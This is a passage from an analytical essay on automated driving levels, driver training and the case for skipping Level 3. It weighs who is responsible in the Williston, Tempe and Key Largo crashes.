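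Kharkwal interviewed examiners and observed mock tests, because experimenting on real candidates would have been unethical. The resulting checklist focuses on monitoring the systems, taking over smoothly and avoiding distraction. Examiners told him they needed hands-on training themselves, and that any new check had to fit into the existing test.

An amendment in the Dutch government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025) also requires candidates for the theory test it governs to know the principles and operation of a vehicle's electronic systems. According to its explanatory text, this mainly means driver assistance.

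The rest of the EU is moving in the same direction. *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) replaces the previous law on driving licences. It came into force on 25 November 2025, according to ECOO's *Vision and eyesight provisions in the updated EU Driving Licences Directive 2025* (2025), a briefing from Europe's optometrists. A European Parliament summary says that the driving test will cover driver-assistance systems, and the transport news site trans.info specifies that the theory test will include their role and limitations. Learners will notice the change only once their own country has adopted the directive into national law.

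Theory tests that ask about the limitations of assistance systems are better than tests that ignored them. But a theory test can cover these systems only in general terms, while drivers need to know where their own cars fail. It also reaches only people who are still taking tests, so someone who passed in 1995 can buy and drive a Level 2 car without being tested on it.

### Names and updates

Drivers who already have a licence learn most of what they know about a system from the seller, the manual, the car's messages and the system's name. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests that the car needs no supervision, but Tesla warned people joining the FSD Beta programme that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they had to pay constant attention.

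The interviews suggest that the name did not mislead these users for long, since they watched FSD Beta more closely than Autopilot. They had seen it make mistakes, and the programme they joined had warned them to expect some. A person who borrows or rents the car has had neither the experience nor the warning, and may take the name literally. The interviews therefore do not settle whether such names are harmless, and a maker cannot cite them to defend choosing one.

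Some governments have acted against misleading names and marketing for driver assistance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for offences covering marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself. In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving, and it tightened its control over remote software updates. Marketing rules limit what sellers may claim, but they do not ensure that buyers understand what they have bought.

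Updates can also make accurate knowledge out of date. One Tesla user told the interviewers that when automatic lane changes were first released, nearly every one cut somebody off or was unsafe in some other way, but that the car now changed lanes about as safely as a human. After such an improvement, a driver who had learned to guard against bad lane changes would have to notice that the danger was now elsewhere. If an update made the system worse in some situation, she might find out only when it failed.

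Software improvements can also make drivers less careful. FSD Beta's users were alert because they often had to correct it. If the software becomes as dependable as Autopilot on an empty motorway, they may begin to treat it as they treat Autopilot, and they will not have learned about its remaining errors from a theory test.

Only the manufacturer knows what an update has changed, so it is best placed to tell drivers, ideally in the car before they first use the new version. Public training cannot easily provide this information. Heikoop and colleagues counted 36 kinds of assistance system on Wikipedia's list in December 2019 and concluded that training would need a way to keep up.

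### Can training close the gap?

Defenders of training can point out that many failures happen because drivers lack knowledge. A driver who does not know that cruise control is still on, or believes that her car recognises every obstacle, needs information, and teaching it costs little compared with redesigning the car. Aviation also shows that people can learn to manage complex automation. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that pilots must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots, and suggest that drivers should likewise have to prove they can actively supervise a car before they may use a Level 3 system.

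The Tesla interviews are the best evidence against relying on driver training. The participants already knew the rule that a course would teach them, and many relaxed anyway when the car was driving well. The pilots' example does not transfer easily either, because pilots train professionally and repeatedly, whereas most people take one driving test in their lives. The experiments on vigilance give good reason to expect that even a well-taught driver will not keep supervising after many uneventful commutes.

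Training can give drivers much of the understanding that tracing requires and some of the skill, especially for takeovers that the car requests. There is no good evidence that it enables drivers to stay attentive for long periods. A manufacturer that knows this cannot meet its own responsibility by recommending a training course.

Licensing could make blame less fair if courts and insurers read too much into it. Once tests cover driver assistance, a prosecutor can say that the driver passed an examination on the limits of such systems. This is stronger evidence that the driver knew those limits than a tap on "I agree" would be. It would be fair to use it against a driver who never checked whether the automation was on, but not as proof that a driver could have watched a nearly faultless car for an hour and caught its one mistake.

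## The case for skipping conditional automation

A driving test cannot ensure that someone who has been reading for an hour will take over well. Some carmakers therefore proposed never selling Level 3 cars and letting drivers look away only once the car could get to safety without their help.

### Two meanings of "dual-mode"

The car they had in mind would be a dual-mode vehicle, with a manual and an automated mode. The Delft researchers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use that term more broadly, for any car with both modes, and their example is Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expected vehicles of this broad kind to be a realistic intermediate step over the next 10 to 15 years.

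A strict dual-mode vehicle never relies on the driver as an emergency fallback while its automation is on. In SAE International's terms, it is a Level 4 car with a steering wheel. In *Volvo opts against fully autonomous cars in urban areas*, Duff (2016) reports that Håkan Samuelsson, then the head of Volvo Cars, described an early version of the idea. Samuelsson did not aim to build a car that could drive itself across a city. Volvo's customers would switch on the automation where driving was no fun, sit back and do something else.

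If a strict dual-mode car reaches roadworks while its owner is asleep, it stops safely and waits until she wakes up and can drive around the cones. A Tesla on Autopilot might follow the old white line into the cones. The Delft team's score of 2 out of 5 for a dual-mode vehicle therefore does not apply to the strict kind.

### The argument

The case for skipping Level 3 has four premises:

- A Level 3 car lets the person in the driver's seat stop paying attention to the road.
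- The car still needs that person to take over at short notice when it cannot cope.
- People who have stopped paying attention do this badly.
- Engineers can build a car that reaches a safe stop without anyone's help.

The conclusion is that makers should go straight to Level 4, either from Level 2 or from manual driving.

Level 3 by definition allows drivers to look away, but how much the car relies on them to take over depends on its design. In 2017, according to Robotics Law Journal, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi planned cars that would give the driver 10 seconds to take over and then slow to a stop in their lane. Nissan and Honda had prepared systems that would wait 30 seconds and then pull over. A driver who sleeps through the request is in much more danger in a car that stops in its lane, though both designs are Level 3.

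In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) concluded that the definition of Level 3 is flawed. They worked out an optimal design for the takeover request and proved that a Level 3 car with such a request is no longer simply "conditional" automation. They infer that at least one important level is missing from the list. UN Regulation 157 has since made the label even less informative, because it requires Level 3 cars to stop by themselves if nobody responds to the request. Such a car needs its driver only in the remaining cases, such as a severe failure, so the objection to Level 3 is really an objection to relying on the driver in those cases.

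### What Google and Ford saw

In the autumn of 2012 Google's car project, now Waymo, lent self-driving Lexus cars to Google employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. They all said the commute had become less stressful and tiring. But one of them turned around at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

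Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that need no human intervention. Avoiding handover was not its only motive, because it also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

Ford's engineers also dozed off while monitoring self-driving test cars, the company's product development chief, Raj Nair, said in Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). Ford tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and even put a second engineer in the car to watch the first, but none of it worked well enough. The company then decided to remove the steering wheel and pedals from the driverless cars it planned for 2021, according to SupplyChainBrain (2017).

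Nobody in these stories was using a Level 3 car, though the stories are often cited as evidence against Level 3. Google's volunteers had promised to watch the road, and Ford's engineers were there to do so. Both groups failed to supervise the car, which is the driver's job at Level 2. A Level 3 user is allowed to stop paying attention. The episodes show how quickly people do that when a car drives well, but not how well they respond when a Level 3 car requests a takeover.

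Makers' figures for how long drivers need to take back control differ enormously. Google's test drivers took control an average of 0.84 seconds after a signal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*, though they were presumably already watching the road. Robotics Law Journal reports research by Volvo in which people needed two minutes to react properly and take back control. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took under half a minute, so Volvo was probably measuring something more demanding than putting a hand on the wheel. A car at 110 km/h covers about 3.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it could give that much notice only of a planned exit. The premise that people take over badly is therefore strong for unplanned events, where time is short, and much weaker for planned exits.

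### Counting the driver's tasks

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, analysed the problem in terms of the driver's tasks, using Jens Rasmussen's 1983 classification of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Rule-based behaviour follows a remembered rule, such as who has priority at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning out a response to an unfamiliar situation, such as the car starting to skid.

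Their baseline was a European driver who has just passed the test. They took 128 skills from a European working group's list for driving tests and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For knowledge, they counted 65 behaviours taught in advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of each a driver still needs while the automation is on.

| Level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge |
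|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3, narrow domain | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3, very wide domain | 43 | 66 | 34 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | 0 or unknown |

Level 3 has two rows because the number of skills the person needs depends on the conditions in which the car can drive itself. A system that works only in traffic jams leaves the person with as much to do as Level 2. With one that works nearly everywhere, the remaining skills are mostly for chores before the trip, such as checking the tyres and the oil. Yet the person remains the fallback, and in an emergency she may need every skill that a manual driver needs, including 85 that she does not otherwise need with this system.

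Heikoop and colleagues conclude that making a human the fallback at Level 3 seems misplaced, and that it may be futile for the driver to retake control after long periods of automated driving. For the same reason, they doubt that a driver can satisfy the tracing condition at high levels of automation. They suggest that designers or control-room operators should carry the responsibility instead.

The counts support this more weakly than they seem to. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks matter more than others, that the numbers at higher levels are partly speculative, and that nobody has tested the framework empirically. The table also lists the tasks the car leaves to the driver, not the tasks she is still able to do. Someone who has braked for other cars for twenty years does not lose the skill in half an hour. The mismatch is only as large as the driver's loss of skill and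 awareness, and Heikoop and colleagues rely on other people's research to establish that loss.

The table's counts can also understate the demands of Level 2, because one difficult task can outweigh many easy ones. Level 2 requires only 14 fewer skills than manual driving, but the number of knowledge-based behaviours rises by 16, mostly because the driver now has to supervise. The vigilance experiments suggest that people cannot sustain that supervision.

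### The makers that promised to skip

The remaining premise is that engineers can build a car that doesn't need a driver. Volvo told Robotics Law Journal (2017) that a Level 4 car needs parallel systems in case one fails, because the person inside has no duty to act as fallback. If the computer that controls the brakes stops working at 110 km/h, for example, a second one has to stop the car.

Driverless taxis show that conditional automation can be skipped in places the operator has chosen. A taxi company can inspect its cars every night and keep them off roads that cause trouble. Skipping it is harder for cars sold to private buyers, who may neglect them for years and will want to use them far from any street the maker has studied.

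Ford later abandoned its plan to skip conditional automation. In 2017 Nair had said that the company would go directly to fully autonomous vehicles, as CleanTechnica reported. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they had backed to build the technology. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, according to Fortune (2022). In March 2023 it set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on hands-off Level 2 and eyes-off Level 3 systems for private cars, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Ford had found that its own engineers could not stay awake in a self-driving car, and six years later it was developing one that would rely on drivers to take over when warned. The warning means that the two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, but Ford did come to accept a role for drivers that it had rejected.

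Volvo took a firmer position. Samuelsson, its CEO, called the Level 3 driving mode "unsafe" in a press release and said that Volvo would skip it (*Volvo CEO Samuelsson在原廠新聞稿中,表達他對Level 3半自動駕駛車輛安全性的憂慮*). Volvo would offer Level 4 in 2021 and accept liability while the car drove itself, as Korosec (2015) had already reported in *Volvo CEO*. According to Autocar's *Why Volvo is redefining autonomous driving*, the company later narrowed its aim to eyes-off driving on motorways, in a car due in 2022 that would itself determine when conditions were good enough.

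When Volvo presented its electric EX90, it still held that people should either supervise a car or not, and that anything in between was potentially unsafe. Ulrich reports in *Volvo's New Sensor Sweet* that the company rejected even hands-free Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise. But the early EX90s came without eyes-off driving. A Volvo safety manager told Auto Express that full self-driving would not arrive until the company knew it was completely safe.

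Of the three, only the Google project did what it had announced, and it did so with taxis. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that Level 3 might "turn out to be a myth". The premise is therefore true of managed fleets, but Ford's and Volvo's experience gives good reason to doubt that it will soon be true of cars that people buy.

### Why Level 3 is in retreat

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both dropped Level 3 from their newest flagships, and Stellantis shelved its own system, AutoDrive, in 2025. The reasons were mostly commercial, so these decisions support the argument for skipping Level 3 less than they appear to. According to S&P Global, Level 3 cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only at low speed and in good weather. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was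 too low to make the system profitable, but that BMW would pursue Level 3 if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis cited high costs, the difficulty of validating the system and limited interest from customers.

According to a McKinsey industry survey cited by TechRider.ro, a Level 3 system for motorways can cost up to 1.5 billion dollars to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. The maker is also liable while the system drives, which adds to the risk. Paul Thomas, who runs the supplier Bosch in North America, said nobody knew whether Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

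The argument for skipping Level 3 is weakest in traffic jams, where a car that gets no response from its driver can stop in its lane with little danger because the cars behind it are slow too. However, customers did not find this version worth the money. They would get more out of a system that works at 130 km/h, but at that speed a late takeover or a stop in the lane is far more dangerous.

Other carmakers are still going ahead with conditional automation. Ford plans an eyes-off system for affordable electric cars from 2028, and General Motors plans one for the same year, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Honda has also announced Level 3 plans, and Mercedes-Benz intends to return to Level 3 with an improved system in a few years. China approved its first Level 3 car in December 2025, although S&P Global noted that the country still prohibited hands-free driving at that level. S&P Global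 expects Level 3 to grow slowly until 2030 and advanced Level 2 to grow much faster.

Few of the makers that gave up Level 3 have replaced it with Level 4. BMW and Mercedes-Benz now promote Level 2 systems instead, which rely on the driver as the fallback all the time. This conflicts with the argument's conclusion that drivers should stop being the fallback.

### Is Level 2 any better?

A Level 2 driver has to catch failures that the system gives no warning of. If people do badly with ten seconds' notice, it is hard to see why a maker should prefer to rely on them with none. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "unsafe valley of automation" from other researchers and place the start of the valley at the lower levels, where the driver first has to monitor the system.

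A maker who rejects Level 3 because people are poor fallbacks should also be wary of Level 2. Supporters of skipping Level 3 can reply that Level 2 drivers are supposed to be looking ahead, so they may see the cones before the car does, and that they need no time to put down a phone because they aren't allowed to hold one. This is true of attentive drivers, but the Google volunteers were supposed to be looking ahead too, and recordings from ordinary roads show that drivers look away more when Level 2 is on. A consistent case for skipping Level 3 would skip Level 2 as well, and go from manual driving, perhaps with emergency braking and other brief interventions, to Level 4.

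One can also argue for keeping Level 3 and improving it. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective*, see the challenge as keeping the fallback-ready user aware of the driving situation, and criticise SAE International's terminology for ignoring what people need to make the transition safely. A display could show the user what lies ahead while she does other work. But the more of the road she has to follow, the less she gains from being allowed to look away, and the closer her job comes to supervision.

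The remaining argument is that a maker should not sell a car that invites drivers to look away until the car can reach a safe stop in every situation that it might hand to them. A Level 3 car for traffic jams could come close to meeting this rule today, but one that relies on the driver after a severe failure at 130 km/h does not meet it. The drawback is that people will keep crashing manually driven cars while makers work on Level 4, and an imperfect Level 3 car might prevent some of those crashes. Nobody has good enough data from Level 3 cars to say how many.

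### The edge of the domain

Even a strict dual-mode car has to hand over control when its motorway ends. But if the car has somewhere safe to wait, a slow response only delays the owner. If she is asleep, the car can park at a service area. It has fewer good options if snow spreads across a whole region and hundreds of cars look for a place to stop at once.

The promise also doesn't cover the minutes after she takes over. Heikoop and colleagues call the boundary above Level 3 a "point-of-no-return" because they assume that a Level 4 user will be almost entirely incapable of resuming manual control. They think even a gradual step down in automation could be hazardous. They were writing about cars that did not yet exist, and an owner who drives through town every day will keep more skill than they assume, but she may still be drowsy or slow to see what the traffic is doing.

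Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 4 car never needs its driver to take over urgently, so designers can simply make it stop at a service area before handing over control. The driver would then start driving as she would after any break. Owners may dislike this because it adds several minutes to a trip, and a maker under pressure from customers may let them take the wheel at speed, which would bring back part of the risk.

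### Fading skills

Drivers get less practice when automation takes over on motorways. Heikoop and colleagues note that drivers could keep their skills by using them regularly, but that this would defeat the purpose of the automation. Under Volvo's 2016 plan, the owner would still have driven on city streets, which are harder than motorways. She might also have had to drive in bad weather, whenever the automation would not operate.

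Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 drivers have 20 crashes a year on motorways and 50 in town. If automation halves the motorway crashes to 10, but the drivers lose enough skill to have 20 percent more crashes in town, the town crashes rise to 60 and the total is still 70. Because motorways are comparatively safe, a smaller percentage increase in crashes elsewhere can cancel even a large improvement there. The true loss of skill may be much smaller, because town driving is also practice. Either way, loss of skill is no reason to prefer Level 3, which takes away the same practice and then relies on the driver's skill in an emergency.

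### Operators at a distance

A Level 4 car without a capable person inside may still need help, which its maker can provide remotely. Heikoop and colleagues suggest that control-room operators could be responsible. This has some appeal, because a company can select and train its operators, give them breaks and replace them when they are tired, none of which a carmaker can do with its customers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who are more cautious, think a remote operator might relieve the driver of tasks she was never trained for, but might also take on new and more complex ones.

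The risk depends on what the company relies on the operator to do. If a car has stopped at the cones and asks for a new path, the operator can take a minute to study the scene. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one operator serves 20 cars, each of which needs three minutes of help every two hours. The operator will be busy about half the time, so nearly half the requests will arrive while the operator is helping another car. The wait is a nuisance for a stationary car, or an obstruction if the car has stopped in a busy lane, but it would be disastrous for a car moving at 110 km/h that needs an answer within seconds.

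In the other arrangement, the operator watches moving vehicles and intervenes when one makes a mistake. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expected a supervisor to monitor small driverless pods continuously in this way, possibly from a distance. A remote supervisor would do the same job as a Level 2 driver while watching more vehicles, seeing only what the cameras transmit, and not feeling how the vehicles move. The operator in Uber's test car failed to prevent a fatal crash even though she was sitting in the car and was paid to watch.

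A remote connection can also fail, perhaps in the same accident or power cut that caused the emergency. The car then has to stop safely on its own, so remote staff cannot make up for a car that is unable to do this.

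## The supervising driver as the person responsible

Few private cars can yet reach safety without help, so most makers of driving automation still rely on a person to supervise it and answer for what it does. At Level 2 this person is the driver, and in Uber's test car it was an employee. Whether it is fair to hold this person responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means, because someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, or have a duty they cannot carry out.

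### Four kinds of responsibility

The four responsibility gaps mentioned earlier come from a 2021 paper by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Each gap is the absence of a kind of responsibility that they think society has reason to preserve. A supervising driver can bear some of these kinds of responsibility better than others.

Culpability means deserving blame for a harm. A supervising driver can be culpable, for instance if she was writing a message when the car left its lane. The question is harder if she was trying to watch and failed.

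Moral accountability would require the supervising driver to explain what the system did. If a Level 2 car follows an old white line into some traffic cones, the driver can explain that she was looking at the lorry beside her, but not why the software followed the white line instead of the yellow one. Only the manufacturer's engineers could explain that, probably with the car's log, so the driver can give at most a partial explanation to an injured road worker who might want a full one.

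Public accountability applies to officials, not to private drivers. If a trial deals only with the driver's conduct, the officials who allowed the car on the road may never have to explain why they thought ordinary people could supervise it.

A driver can meet part of her active responsibility by learning where her car fails, putting her phone out of reach and switching the automation off on unsuitable roads. But she may be unable to watch a nearly faultless car for hours, which is also part of that responsibility.

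Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that all four gaps need closing, and that attempts to close only one, such as giving AI systems legal personhood so that there is always someone to sue, fall short. Making the driver pay for every crash has a similar weakness, because it compensates the victims but neither explains the car's behaviour nor makes the next driver better able to prevent a crash.

### A fair chance to avoid the crash

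The argument against blaming supervising drivers has two premises and a conclusion:

- It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had a fair chance to avoid it.
- People who supervise driving automation often lack a fair chance to avoid the harm it causes.
- So it is often unfair to blame them for that harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise in this general form, but "a fair chance" combines two requirements. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that punishment is fair only if the person had both the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. A driver has the opportunity if the hazard is visible early enough to act on, and the capacity if she can notice it and respond. If a car swerves towards the cones a second before reaching them, she has no real opportunity. If the cones were in plain view for ten seconds but her attention had faded after an hour of uneventful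 driving, she had the opportunity, and the dispute is about her capacity.

Takeover experiments show that some warnings are too short for many drivers. Vigilance experiments show that attention declines, but participants still detected most of what they were looking for. A driver who missed an obvious hazard therefore cannot excuse herself just by pointing out that people's attention declines on average. The evidence supports the word "often" in the second premise for sudden failures, but much more weakly for slow ones.

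Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), considered whether the user of an autonomous car should have a duty to watch and intervene. They thought such a duty made sense only while people could carry it out. They also considered whether users might be responsible simply for taking the risk of using the car. A user whose car crashes has taken no greater risk than other users and has only been less lucky, so they proposed that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

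That argument concerned self-driving cars, but it also applies to drivers who supervise carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 drivers supervise equally well and each has a one in 10,000 chance of missing a dangerous error during the year. About ten of them will crash. Those ten supervised no worse than the other 99,990, so it is fair to collect insurance premiums from everyone and unfair to single out the ten for blame. The argument doesn't excuse a driver who supervised worse than the others.

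### Choosing the automation and choosing the phone

Those who blame the supervising driver can reply that she caused her own inability to react in time. A drunk driver cannot excuse a crash by saying that he was too drunk to brake, because he is to blame for driving drunk. Similarly, the supervising driver chose to switch on the automation and may also have chosen to pick up a phone.

A driver who switches on a Level 2 system on a clear motorway is using it as the maker intended and the authorities allow, and she may reasonably believe that it makes her safer. Blaming her for this choice makes sense only if she could have foreseen that she would lose attention, and people who have just bought such a car have little reason to expect that. Her choice may justify making her insure against the risk, but it is a poor reason to blame her. There is more reason to blame her if she knows that the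 road is unsuitable for the system.

Picking up a phone is a deliberate act, and every driver knows that it is dangerous. A driver who was looking at her phone also cannot use the excuse that she could not have seen the cones. Recordings of real driving suggest that people do other things more often when automation is on, and a maker that knows this shares the blame for selling a system that makes phone use more likely. That need not reduce the driver's blame, because two parties can each be fully at fault for the same crash.

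A driver's mind can wander while her eyes are on the road, and she may never have decided to stop paying attention. Whether it is fair to blame her for the lapse therefore often depends on whether it was voluntary, and a crash investigator may have no way to find out.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm argues that we should think of automated cars as acting together with the people who start, supervise and manage them, not on their own. He thinks there is less reason to worry about responsibility gaps once we look at who has these roles. At Level 2, the roles are divided between the driver, who supervises the automation and can start and stop it, and the maker, which manages the system over years and can change its software and see how it performs across a whole fleet. Nyholm's approach makes it easier to find people who are responsible, but we also have to ask what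 each of them was able to do.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving his Tesla Model S east on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, an oncoming lorry turned left across his two lanes towards a side road at 4:36 in the afternoon. The car failed to detect the lorry and crashed.

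Investigators calculated that Brown had at least ten seconds to see the lorry and act. At 74 mph (119 km/h), his car covered about 330 metres in that time. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car passed under the trailer.

In its final report, adopted in September 2017, the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it blamed on over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop attending for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out. Automotive Fleet reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had lacked safeguards to keep drivers from using it on certain roads.

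Ten seconds gave Brown a fair opportunity to react. Whether he also had the capacity to react depends on why he did not. Investigators could not establish what he was doing, and the record of the car's movements is consistent with either reading or inattention. He was at fault if he was reading, but he has a much better excuse if he was looking ahead without taking in what he saw, after more than half an hour in which the car had done nearly all the steering.

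### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

The Uber crash allows a more detailed reconstruction because the car recorded its own classifications and a camera filmed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at about ten at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

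| Time | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| Next four seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and restarts its prediction of her path each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Looking ahead |
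| 0.02 s before | Automation switches off | Takes the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | – | Brakes |

Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because the software often raised false alarms and they did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. They relied on the operator to brake in a real emergency, but the car did not alert her until the delay had passed. Uber had also recently reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

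The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, rarely checking recordings of its operators, and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. It found that Arizona had not overseen the tests well enough, which is a failure of public accountability.

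Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county attorney said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at work messages and only listening to a television programme on her own phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. There was no trial, so no jury weighed her explanation or compared her conduct with Uber's.

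### Tracking and tracing in the two crashes

Calvert and colleagues found that nobody satisfied tracing in these two crashes, and they conclude that tracking failed too. They argue that a car about to hit something should brake or swerve, for moral, social and legal reasons, and neither car did so in time.

Calvert and colleagues draw their conclusion about tracking too quickly. They say that a crash need not indicate a loss of control, and that a human driver might not have prevented these crashes either. A single failure to brake therefore cannot show that a car does not respond to people's reasons unless we know why it failed. Their explanation of the failures relied on earlier, partly provisional information, and the final reports correct it.

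They wrote that an impaired sensor appeared to have caused problems in Florida. The NTSB found that the system had not been designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and could not do so. This design limit supports their conclusion better than a faulty sensor would, since every car with that system would have had it.

In the Tempe crash, the software kept track of Herzberg but misjudged what she was and where she was going, and then waited a second before acting. It did not dismiss her as a false alarm and ignore her, as a report they repeated had claimed. The delay served a human reason, because Uber's engineers wanted smooth driving without needless braking. The car responded to that reason when a far more important one, Herzberg's life, should have taken priority. It failed to track the relevant human reasons properly because identifiable people at Uber had put those reasons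 in the wrong order.

The later facts also weaken their inference that the makers understood the whole system, including the driver. Uber's software could not classify a person as a pedestrian unless she was near a crossing. Uber told its operators to pay attention, but its managers seldom checked whether they did. Uber's staff therefore seem to have lacked some of the understanding that tracing requires, whether or not they were also reluctant to accept responsibility.

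Vasquez is harder to excuse than the Delft reading suggests. Calvert and colleagues are right that naming someone as the person in control does not make her able to control anything. But Vasquez was a trained employee, paid to watch the road, and according to the NTSB she had a fair chance to see Herzberg and gave it up by using her phone. The unfairness in this case is mostly that others were not held responsible too.

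### Key Largo, Florida, 2019

The car's driver survived the third crash, and a civil court examined both his conduct and the carmaker's. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which separates agreed facts from disputed ones.

George McGee was driving home to Key Largo on 25 April 2019 in a Tesla Model S that he had owned for about three months. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that two-lane rural road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph (100 km/h), which suspended Autopilot's limit but left the automated steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the pedal. It gave him no other alert until the last two seconds.

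The road ended at a junction with a stop sign. McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of it from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), about 11 seconds away at his speed. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it on the floor. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert and no stated cause. McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

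McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later testified that he had understood before the crash that it was his job to react to stop signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He has no excuse under the fair-chance argument, because he had the time and the ability to avoid the crash but turned his attention to his phone.

McGee knew that the car would not stop at signs, but he believed that on Autopilot it would stop for a parked car. That mistake may explain why he felt able to reach for the phone. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, suggested that he expected the car to make up for his inattention. She conceded that McGee had not testified to this, that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found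 that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

Tesla also had information about McGee that he could not be expected to weigh himself. During his three months with the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last trip, it had already locked him out once, and one more warning would have locked him out again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Cummings thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

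The company therefore knew more about the danger than McGee, the driver, who had accepted the responsibility. This resembles the invented case of the engineer and the driver who each meet half of the tracing condition, except that McGee also did something plainly wrong.

### The verdict against Tesla

McGee settled with the victims separately, and the case against Tesla went to a jury in Miami. The jury considered three alleged design defects and a claim that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, monitored their attention by more than their hands on the wheel, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

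In August 2025 the jurors assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said he had made the car go by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that safety features that protect many people will always embolden some reckless drivers, and that carmakers will offer fewer of these features if juries punish them for those drivers' behavior. It claimed that evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and the handling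 of the car's data had turned the jury against the company.

The argument about 2019 technology is reasonable for automatic braking, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for things that are no danger. It is less convincing for the other two features. Tesla's manual reserved automated steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on the road to Key Largo. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had advised Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla can fairly answer that no single car had all three features. The victims' experts could offer only an informed guess about whether the features missing from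 McGee's car would have changed what he did that evening.

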